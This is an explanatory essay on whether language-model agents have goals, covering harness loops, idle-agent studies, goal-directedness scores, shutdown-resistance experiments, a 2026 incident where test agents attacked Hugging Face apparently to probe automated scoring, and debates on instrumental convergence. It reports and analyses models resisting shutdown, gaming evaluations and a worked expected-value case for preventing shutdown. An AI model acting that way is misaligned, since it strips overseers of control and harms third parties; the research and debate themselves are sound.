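The writer Ted Chiang argues that language models are not conscious by comparing a conversation with one to a Word document (quoted in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, 2026). Nobody thinks that opening a document containing a conversation creates the speakers, or that closing it ends their existence. The comparison fits the stored conversation well but a running model less well, because Word can only display a reply that someone has already written, while a model computes a new one.

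### Building an agent from the model

A harness is the ordinary software that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out its commands and returns the results. Consider the office manager whose 02:00 backup stopped because the second disk was full. If she gave the job to a language model with a harness, it might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model her request, which is to make sure that today's files are safely copied, along with a list of the commands it can use.
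2. The model returns a command to check the space on the second disk.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the result, that the disk is full, to the text.
4. The harness calls the model again with the longer text, and the model returns a command to copy the files to a third disk.
5. The harness runs this command too, adds the result and calls the model again, until a stopping rule ends the loop.

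The loop might stop when the model outputs the word "done" or when the harness has made a certain number of calls. The agents in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) work in much the same way. The researchers discarded any run that had not finished after a reasonable number of steps, usually around a hundred.

The loop adjusts its steps to get the files copied safely, although nobody wrote a rule about full disks. Neither the harness nor the model could do this alone, because the harness contains no instructions for making a backup and the model has no access to a disk.

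The text gets longer with every step and eventually becomes too long or too expensive to send. Many harnesses therefore have a memory, which can be as simple as a file of notes. The model returns a command to save a note, and the harness puts the note back into the text when needed.

Memory complicates Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system's policy would adapt if its actions had different effects. The model alone seems to fail, like the mouse that has stopped learning, because its parameters don't change while people use it. But if the copy command starts to damage files, the harness adds the error messages to the text, the model returns a different command, and a saved note prevents the same mistake the next night. The system as a whole has then changed its policy, even though the model has applied the same policy to a different text.

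So far the manager has to make the request, but a timer can remove this step, as it did for the ordinary backup program. OpenClaw, an always-on assistant that can message its user through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, runs its model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some account types. Each scheduled run is called a heartbeat.

At each heartbeat, the software sends the model a fixed text where a user's message would normally go. The text is an instruction to read a checklist, follow it strictly, and reply with an all-clear code if nothing needs attention. If the reply is just the code, the software discards it without notifying the user. The checklist might include looking for urgent email, or asking the user during the day whether she needs anything. If there is no checklist, the software calls the model anyway and leaves it to work out what to do. If the user adds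 an instruction to update the checklist when it gets out of date, the system can change what it will do at later heartbeats.

Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in another assistant, Hermes. When a conversation is idle and the set time has passed, the timer sends its prompt as an ordinary user message, so the model receives the same kind of input as it would from a person.

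### Where to draw the boundary

Whether such a system starts itself depends on which parts we count as the system.

| What we count as the system | Does it start itself? | Does it correct toward a target? | Does it keep anything for the next task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No | Only within the text of an answer | No |
| The model and a simple harness | No | Yes | No |
| The model, harness, memory and timer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

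Someone who says that a language model never does anything unprompted can therefore agree with someone who says that an AI assistant checked her email at three in the morning without being asked, because they are talking about different systems.

A heartbeat starts the model on a timer, just as a schedule starts the 02:00 backup, so a sceptic can fairly say that the timer doesn't show initiative. But the backup takes the same steps every time, while the steps that follow a heartbeat depend on what the model finds in the inbox.

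The sceptic might also compare a model on a timer to Laplane's patients, who did almost nothing unless someone prompted them. If a nurse spoke to such a patient every half hour, he might get a good deal done, but nobody would say that he had recovered his initiative. The cases differ because we already regard the patient as a complete person, so the nurse is clearly someone else. A language model is a component, and engineers decide what to connect it to, so it has no comparable claim to be a complete agent without its timer. If surgeons could implant a device that did the nurse's job, many people would say that the patient was starting things for himself again.

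There may be no single right boundary. We need to consider the whole assistant, including the timer, to predict whether anyone will notice an urgent email overnight, but mostly just the model to explain why the assistant's messages are so polite. Barandiaran and colleagues would not count the assistant as an agent, because people have to decide which parts belong to it.

Even if we treat the whole assistant as one system, its goals aren't its own, because the user writes the checklist, sets the interval between heartbeats and can turn them off. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the end goals of today's AI agents, while the systems form the plans and smaller goals needed to reach them. They add that this division isn't part of what agency means, because people and other animals change their end goals as well as their plans.

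### Karnofsky and Gwern on tools and agents

People were already arguing about how tools relate to agents before language models could do much. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between the two. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which planned routes much better than he could but did not drive the car. Karnofsky thought that far more powerful AI could work in the same way. A tool and an agent might both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the agent would then carry out the action, while the tool would show the user its calculation and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought the tool would be much safer.

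Gwern replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" is a metaphor, since the pressure he describes comes from the people who build and buy the tools. A tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slow, and a firm that trades in fractions of a second can't use one. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses actions can also choose which data to learn from, which experiments to try and how much computation to spend on a problem.

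Early chatbots based on language models fitted Karnofsky's description fairly well, because they produced text and a person decided what to do with it. Developers then added harnesses, which could turn the same models into agents without changing their weights. Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99 percent said they were exploring or developing agents. Some may only have been considering the idea, but the industry is clearly moving toward agents.

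Chai and Railton's explanation is close to Gwern's. A driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every turn, and dangerous if it had to consult someone before braking. They also cite AlphaZero's developers, who reported that its play improved as human input was removed. This supports Gwern's claim about intelligence, at least for games, where a program can practise millions of times without doing any harm.

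People will pay for a model to act on its own initiative when that is useful to them, but the cost also gives them a reason to limit its activity. OpenClaw skips a heartbeat if the checklist is empty, because every call to the model costs money. Users can also restrict heartbeats to certain hours and start each one without the full conversation, which can cut the text sent from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000.

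So Gwern seems to have been right that many tools would become agents. Karnofsky's distinction is still useful, but it is now often between two ways of using the same model.

### Three explanations of what agents do

When an agent based on a language model does something surprising, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **A goal in the prompt.** The agent is pursuing what its instructions ask for, perhaps in a way nobody expected. Changing the instructions should change the behaviour.
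- **A pattern learned from human text.** The model continues the text as a person or fictional character in that situation might. Details that make the situation more familiar should then affect the behaviour even if they are irrelevant to the task.
- **A lasting goal of the system.** Training or memory has left the system with something that it pursues under many different instructions. The behaviour should then survive changes in wording and task.

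More than one explanation can be true. A model may have learned from human text how to pursue a goal given in the prompt, and training can turn a learned pattern into a lasting goal. People also easily see human motives where there are none. Language Log quotes the abstract of a 2026 paper by Adrian de Wynter, who built a simple neural network inside the video game *Age of Empires II* to make this point. De Wynter argues that anyone who claims a language model has a human-like attribute needs explicit criteria for measuring it, because otherwise the result depends on how the system looks to us.

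### Agents with no assigned task

A system's lasting goal, if it has one, might show when nobody gives the system anything to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, telling each in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each model ran in a loop, with the final output of one cycle used as the input to the next. It could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time.

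None of the 18 agents did nothing, and Szeider sorted what they did into three patterns.

In seven runs, including all six with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent studied ant colonies and designed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning trails as well as attractive ones. It couldn't run the code it wrote, but it found four bugs by working through it.

In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it read its own notes first. It then recorded that the prediction had failed and designed a better experiment.

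In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. All three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did this.

The prompt explains some of this behaviour, because it was not quite free of tasks. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore, so an agent that studied ant colonies was following instructions. The prompt also stated that the agent existed in cycles, which may well have suggested the topic of its own existence.

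Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the rest. People have written a lot about managing projects and about machines that wonder whether they are conscious, so the content of these runs is not very surprising.

The best evidence for something lasting is that some models behaved the same way in all three runs. But three runs are few, and all the models with a stated temperature ran at 0.2 or below, which makes repeated runs more alike. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because xAI's Grok 4 ran at 0 and showed a different pattern each time. A consistent tendency isn't the same as a goal. A man who talks about football whenever there is a silence may not have the goal of getting football discussed. To find out whether an agent had a goal, Szeider would have had to interfere with it and see whether it returned to its project. In one Opus run, the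 operator questioned a connection the agent had made with Gödel's theorems in logic, and the agent gave it up and moved on to scientific theories of consciousness, so it doesn't seem to have been firmly attached to a particular line of inquiry.

No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its limits or tried to continue after its session. The agents had few ways to do any of this, but they could have asked the operator. This is some evidence against a general drive to survive in these models, at least when nothing seems to threaten them.

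Szeider also had the models rate how much experience each agent had, from 1 (none) to 10 (the full richness of human experience). Each of the six models rated all 18 records, including its own. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own records an average of 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave theirs 8.3. Yet Grok gave Sonnet's records 9.3. The models agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. These ratings are unlikely to measure feeling, because a model's rating of "itself" seems to depend heavily on whose text it receives.

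### How fully a model pursues a given goal

Szeider removed the assigned goal, whereas Everitt and colleagues assigned one and measured how fully each model used its abilities to achieve it. An agent may do badly because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not separate these, so Everitt and colleagues proposed another:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

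A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

The tasks took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically about 10 percent of the block's height. The researchers also tested how accurately the model could measure blocks when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy.

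For example, two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its actual towers average 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on this task and three others, with 30 runs of each. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum. All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are probably a poor guide to how current models would do.

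The models clearly built towers because the prompt gave them that goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap.

The model might have learned the effect of discouragement from human text, since people who think their work is pointless tend to do it badly. But it could also have taken the remark as an instruction to save effort, in which case saving effort would be part of the prompted goal.

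The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This is evidence of a lasting tendency to pursue whatever goal the prompt gives, rather than of any particular lasting goal. The researchers scored only progress toward the assigned goal. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. If so, a low score for building towers might partly reflect a lasting goal of being brief.

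*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers changed an agent's environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that needed an intermediate goal, as one would expect of a system pursuing a goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected its behaviour, which looks more like a learned response to familiar cues. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, a method that may eventually help to distinguish between cases where the behaviour looks the same.

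### The shutdown experiments

The most widely discussed evidence for a lasting goal concerns self-preservation. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models, on learning they were about to be shut down mid-task, interfered with the shutdown. Many readers concluded that the models wanted to survive, but Palisade's researchers have since said that they never claimed this and that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

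*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later version of the study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

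An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar setup in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They suspected that the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the maths or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each of several sets of instructions. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its work.

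| What the model learned about the shutdown | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing before the shutdown notice | 7% |
| It might get a notice and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

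With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs, even when told that they would be wiped and replaced.

These results are what we would expect if the system were pursuing a goal given in the prompt. The last row of the table is especially useful, because a system that wanted to survive would have as much reason to avoid shutdown after finishing the maths as while doing it. Similarly, a student who keeps writing after the bell because she wants to finish her exam will leave willingly once she has finished.

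Human text may also have contributed, since stories and puzzles often include an obstacle that the hero is supposed to get around. In 33 percent of the runs where Gemini did not comply immediately, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the real challenge. When the instructions had warned it in advance, there were fewer such runs, but the share rose to 89 percent. This suspicion also makes the test a poor guide to what a model would do if it treated the threat as real.

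The evidence for a lasting goal of survival is weak, but the results with clearer instructions don't rule one out. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models may have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but given more weight to an explicit order. Such reasoning would apply to almost any task, so it could become a problem even if survival was never the aim. One reply was that wanting to finish a particular task explains the results without a general tendency to self-preservation. The two positions predict much the same behaviour in this experiment, but would differ more in a long task where no instruction mentioned shutdown and nobody would notice if the agent avoided it.

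Grok 4 is harder to explain. It often resisted shutdown in Palisade's study even when plainly told to comply, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test it. Thorstad replies that it was only one of thirteen models, that the study used a single task and that nothing harmful was at stake. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about AI in general, but they don't explain why Grok behaved differently. Its training may have left it with an unusually strong tendency to finish tasks, which would be a lasting property but not a desire to live.

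### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they write that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scoring worked.

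The prompt only partly explains this motive. The agents had a test to pass, but people who set a cybersecurity test want the problems solved, not the scoring system fooled. Training might explain the rest. As Turner points out, training favours anything that always accompanies reward, and a passing score on an automated test is an obvious candidate. If that happened, the models had something like a lasting goal of getting good scores, but a single incident can't establish this.

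Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents said they were "sacrificing" themselves for the benefit of the "swarm", which is hard to explain as self-preservation. People have written many stories about heroic sacrifice, so this may be another learned pattern, at least in the choice of words. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records, and they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

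The sacrifices again raise the question of where to draw the system's boundary. If each agent is a separate system with the goal of passing its own test, it is puzzling that any would accept failure to help the others. If the whole group is the system, an agent's failure can serve the group's goal, as when a chess program gives up a pawn to win the game.

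## A hypothetical superintelligence with no feelings

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were limited in what they could do, and nobody can be certain that they felt nothing. To avoid both complications, suppose somebody builds a superintelligence, a system far better than any person at almost every kind of thinking, and it has no feelings. It might do nothing, like the idle computer, or it might pursue something so effectively that people could not stop it.

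### Yudkowsky's proposal

In *Nonsentient Optimizers*, a blog post from December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people deliberately try to build a superintelligence with no feelings. The proposal grew out of a worry about AIs that predict what people will do. Such an AI has to model people, and a detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person, trapped inside the machine. To avoid this, programmers would need a test that could show for certain that a computation is not a person. Yudkowsky suggested using the same knowledge to build a very powerful optimiser that was not itself a person.

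His simplest reason for wanting this was that he was not ready to be a father. Anyone who creates a person has to worry about whether that person's life will be worth living, and making a powerful AI safe is already hard enough.

In a follow-up post, he said the strongest reason to build the first system without feelings is that nobody can undo the creation of a person. He imagined a sentient AI that gets lonely and makes trillions of companions. They are peaceful and support themselves, but they care strongly about making giant cheesecakes. If they sued for the right to vote, humanity would have to either deny it to trillions of people or let them turn most of the galaxy into cheesecake. Even one sentient superintelligence might cause similar trouble if it mattered more morally than the whole human species. If the first system feels nothing, its makers can add feelings later.

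None of this shows that an unfeeling superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky compared the question to the claim that nobody could build a safe AI because every intelligence must have free will. He thought that claim was confused. Any planner has to consider several actions before it knows which it will choose, so an AI will have free will in that sense. But it needn't share our puzzlement about free will, and considering alternatives gives it no reason to rebel. Consciousness might likewise be several things that we treat as one, only some of which a powerful optimiser needs. He admitted that sentience might also be unavoidable. In that case, the best fallback might be something like Chalmers's Vulcans, which are conscious but can't suffer.

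Some commenters on the follow-up post were not persuaded. One denied that sentience brings moral rights, since he thought people grant rights out of empathy, and partly to secure the same rights for themselves. Others complained that the choice of cheesecake biased the example. If the new beings wanted to fill the universe with as many conscious minds as it could hold, we would have just as little room, but it is much less obvious that we would be right to stop them.

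The most awkward objection for Yudkowsky was that "sentient" might turn out not to be a coherent concept, so that looking for a test for nonpersons would be like looking for a test for nonfairies. A programmer who can't say what sentience is will have trouble certifying that a machine lacks it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build the system, but we can still ask what the system would do.

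### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players, which he developed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

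AlphaZero wants at most to win the game in front of it. Omohundro's chess robot has a much broader goal and understands the world outside the board, and he thinks it would behave very badly as a result. Nothing in its goal counts against theft or murder. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and even to kill a roboticist who keeps trying. It could use more computing power, and money to hire chess tutors, so it has a reason to break into other machines and rob banks. It would also resist being made to care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

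Omohundro assumed that the robot would choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In a 2008 conference talk, published the following year as *AGI-08 Talk*, he explained why he expected advanced systems to come to choose this way. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep driving in a circle, wasting time and energy. A system that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. The need may be less pressing than he suggests, since a system that rarely faces such choices loses little by keeping the flaw.

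Omohundro allowed some exceptions. If programmers told the robot to maximise its internal count of wins instead of telling it to win games, it could just increase the number and never play. He compared this to the rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and ignored food. He thought the problem goes away if the goal concerns what happens in the world.

In the same talk, Omohundro considered a safety measure in which programmers might make the system feel nauseous at the thought of changing its own code. He expected a clever system to treat the nausea as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building another machine to run the improved code. In this example, the system's goal drives it to act despite a feeling that holds it back.

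People still told him that his argument applied only to emotional systems, or only to evolved ones. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he replied that it applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees and bacteria. A system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is turned off. Similarly, a committee can defend its budget without having emotions of its own, although a critic will point out that its members have emotions.

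### Bostrom's two theses

The word "drive" may have caused some of the misunderstanding. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) objected that the word suggests a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. Filing a tax return helps people avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals, but we would not normally say that people have a drive to do it. Bostrom restated the idea as two theses that do not refer to drives.

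The **orthogonality thesis** is that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on what its final goals can be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. There are some exceptions. A very simple system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

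Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support the orthogonality thesis, because a system could then learn everything without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if beliefs can motivate, the system might have standing desires strong enough to outweigh that motivation. It might even be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponded to a belief or a desire, and still work toward a goal. Philosophers who reserve "desire" for states linked to feeling could accept this description of a dangerous machine without changing their theory.

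Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that planning skill alone would not make an AI a threat to humanity. They think a threatening AI would need a richer kind of intelligence that includes reflecting on its goals, and that a system with that ability would look for ethical coherence and might give up an arbitrary goal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of goals. This seems right, and those people also had feelings to reflect on.

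The **instrumental convergence thesis** is that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that places no value on its own existence still has a reason to survive if it could help achieve its goal in the future. A bacterium's steering helps keep it alive, but for this agent survival is only a means to its goal.

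Survival in the ordinary sense may not matter much for software. If a program can copy itself, losing any one copy need not be a setback, as long as something continues to pursue the same goal. Critics have also questioned particular items on the list. According to Bales and colleagues, Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its improved successor's goals.

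### A five percent risk of shutdown

A system can have a reason to survive without feeling fear. Suppose its only goal is to produce as many units of some product as it can. It will produce 1,000 units if it keeps running, but there is a 5 percent chance that its operators will shut it down before it produces any. Its expected output is therefore 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 units. By giving up 10 units, it could make the shutdown impossible and raise its expected output to 990. If it always chooses the action with the higher expected output, it will prevent the shutdown.

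It would do the same if it had to give up any amount below 50 units, because a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 units is an expected loss of 50. A person in its position might be terrified, but her terror would not change these numbers and might make her worse at calculating them.

The answer does depend on details of the situation.

| Change to the example | Expected result if it does nothing | Expected result if it tries to prevent shutdown |
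|---|---|---|
| No change | 950 | 990 |
| After a shutdown, a replacement would produce 800 units | 990 | 990 |
| There is a 10% chance that the attempt fails and gets it shut down | 950 | 891 |
| Its goal deducts 100 units for disobeying its operators | 950 | 890 |
| Its only goal was to deliver one answer, and it has done so | 1 answer | 1 answer |

The replacement illustrates Bostrom's point about copies. If a successor would produce more than 800 units, the system does better to let itself be shut down.

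The risk that resistance will fail is more worrying, because it falls as a system becomes more capable. With the other numbers unchanged, resistance isn't worthwhile if the chance of it backfiring is above about 4 percent. A weak system might therefore cooperate for years, while a stronger one with the same goal might not.

Deducting units for disobedience works in this example, and Omohundro also recommended adding terms to a system's goal that favour cooperation. But the deduction has to be larger than what the system gains by disobeying. If 100,000 units were at stake instead of 1,000, preventing the shutdown would be worth 5,000, and a deduction of 100 would hardly reduce that.

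The system that has already delivered its answer gains nothing by staying on, but a system whose goal was for its user to *have the right answer* could never be completely sure that it had succeeded. Bostrom describes a similar problem in a footnote about an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake, and keep acquiring resources for further checks as long as it gave up nothing it cared about by doing so. A system could also do harm while it is still working on a modest question. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers for the job.

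### Two claims about goals

The arithmetic supports the claim that a system can pursue a goal dangerously without feeling anything. Bales and colleagues point out that the argument for AI risk does not depend on machines becoming conscious or having humanlike desires. If sentience proved unavoidable, as Yudkowsky feared it might, every superintelligence would feel something. But the feeling might only accompany its intelligence, and it would still resist shutdown because of the 40 extra units.

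The arithmetic doesn't support the separate claim that advanced AI systems will pursue goals by default, because the example starts with a system that already has a goal. Bostrom's theses don't support it either. Bales and colleagues note that both assume AI systems will have goals of some kind, and suggest that this assumption deserves more scrutiny.

People on both sides tend to confuse the question of whether ambition requires emotion with the question of whether a particular machine will be ambitious. Those who say computers will never have ambitions because they have no emotions overlook the chess robot. But explaining why ambition doesn't require emotion is not yet a reason to think that a particular machine will be ambitious.

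### Drexler's case against drives by default

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in detail that AI systems don't acquire such goals by default. He published the argument in November 2025 in the essay *The Resource Frame*, which he substantially revised and retitled in January 2026. He thinks we expect an intelligent machine to look after itself because every intelligence we have known is a product of evolution. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, which either survive to reproduce or don't, so self-preservation comes before everything else. Training adjusts a program's parameters to make it better at predicting text, answering questions or following instructions, and doesn't reward the program for surviving.

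An animal has to grow, reproduce and act to live, but an AI system doesn't, because people can copy, update and start it when they need it. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when somebody gives it one. He remarks that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play often, or at all, which describes AlphaZero well.

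Drexler accepts the arguments for instrumental convergence, given their conditions, one of which is that a system *acts on* final goals and does not merely reason about them. He also allows that a system could come to act on such goals. Designers might build it that way, or it might learn the habit from its training text, much of which concerns people who want to stay alive and gain power. He thinks a habit learned from text would be easier to change than a drive around which the whole system was organised.

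For large projects, he proposes dividing the work. One AI system would suggest plans, people would choose among them, and other systems would carry out limited parts of the chosen plan or monitor the results. Companies and governments already manage large projects in much the same way. He thinks every part could be superhumanly intelligent without any single agent pursuing a goal of its own.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, like Drexler, compare AI development to breeding domestic animals. They argue that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but developers can select for docility, as people did with dogs. They add that AI systems could still become dangerous if they went feral and began to reproduce without human supervision.

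Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that intelligence brings no urge to dominate. He sees that urge as a feature of social species and points out that orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, have little interest in ruling one another. The people who most want power are also not usually the most intelligent.

LeCun is probably right about the urge to dominate, but Omohundro's robot doesn't have one. It takes over other computers because they would help it play chess. The orthogonality thesis itself implies that a superintelligence need not want power for its own sake. LeCun's other answer, that engineers will build in guardrails, is more relevant. A guardrail would work something like the deduction for disobedience in the table, but it would be hard to make it strong enough for every situation.

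Drexler's argument is more to the point, because it challenges the assumption that there will be a goal at all. But he also claims that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that *all* sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, whereas he only has to show that some designs avoid this. That is true if the question is whether a safe design is possible. But what will happen depends on which designs people actually use, and one company with a dangerous agent could do a great deal of harm no matter how many of its competitors had sensible ones.

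*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes how a company might build such an agent by mistake. A machine called Iron Ore AI has the goal of producing pig iron and seems harmless because it knows so little. As it learns more, it finds out that there is ore under towns and that the residents will object to moving. Jebari and Lundborg thought that only someone who wanted to create a general agent was likely to build a machine like this. That was fairly reassuring in 2020, but much of the AI industry has since set out to build agents for as many kinds of work as possible.

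### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that AI systems will develop goals as they become more competent, whether or not anyone intends it. By 2023, people were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and asking when the researchers who had expected agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models' not wanting much was more or less the same fact as their being bad at long projects, such as large engineering works or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing.

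Soares reasons that long projects keep running into unforeseen problems. A system that switched to another goal at each setback would never finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to its target. He says that such a system wants the target "in the behaviorist sense", and he makes no claim about what, if anything, it feels. He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to say that it does.

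In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain why evolution has produced this sort of behaviour so often. They start with a thermostat, which can't learn from its failures.

The next example is a digger wasp that the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, forty times in all. In another colony of the same species, however, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

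A beaver can probably do better still. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that it might picture how another twig would affect a leak, and look for a different sort of twig if the first ones were rotten. Each improvement helps an animal deal with problems that its fixed habits don't cover, so selection can favour a little planning long before anything like human intelligence evolves. They make the same point about drivers. Memorising the turns for one journey doesn't help with a new one, but a driver who has learned the street map can plan a route between any two points.

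This is a plausible explanation of why planning is useful, and it doesn't depend on feeling. But it doesn't explain why a system would have a lasting goal. The driver can use her knowledge of the map to go anywhere, but that doesn't mean there is somewhere she always wants to go. Soares needs a lasting goal for his most worrying conclusion, that a system good at getting around obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

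Another reason he expects trouble is that a system may not end up with the goal its trainers had in mind. He makes the same comparison with evolution as Turner, and adds that people went on to invent birth control. Bales and colleagues describe a small, artificial example, a program that researchers trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. The program evidently had a goal, or at least a habit, that its designers had not intended, though collecting shields is a long way from resisting shutdown.

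### Christiano's answer

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Soares's post. He considered a system that is very good at identifying which action would produce the most of some outcome X, and asked what it would do if given a question about Y instead. It might keep steering toward X, or it might simply use the same skill for Y.

If it switches to Y, its user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Christiano thought this was crucial, because arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. He accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". A system that finishes a long task may have wanted to finish it by definition, but that doesn't mean it wants anything in the sense that would lead it to undermine a safety test.

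One answer to Christiano was that long tasks are too unpredictable for a system to hand over a finished plan. Nobody could list all the moves for a chess game in advance, because the right move depends on what the opponent does. Somebody has to keep running the planner, so people have to be able to trust the planner itself. This doesn't fully answer his objection, because one could ask the planner for a good next step each time something changes, and it wouldn't need a lasting goal to provide one.

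Another commenter suggested how training might produce a planner of this kind. The AI would work on a six-month project, and a person would rate how promising each hour's work seemed. The AI would then learn to take steps that look good to the rater, and would be less likely to develop a goal about how things stand six months later. The commenter accepted that the AI might also be less effective, and that nobody knew by how much.

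A different reply was that Christiano had made the word "want" cover too much. It would be clearer to say that a prompted language model does want things, and then ask separately how well people can see and control its wants. This seems better to me than arguing over a definition, and Christiano can still make the same argument.

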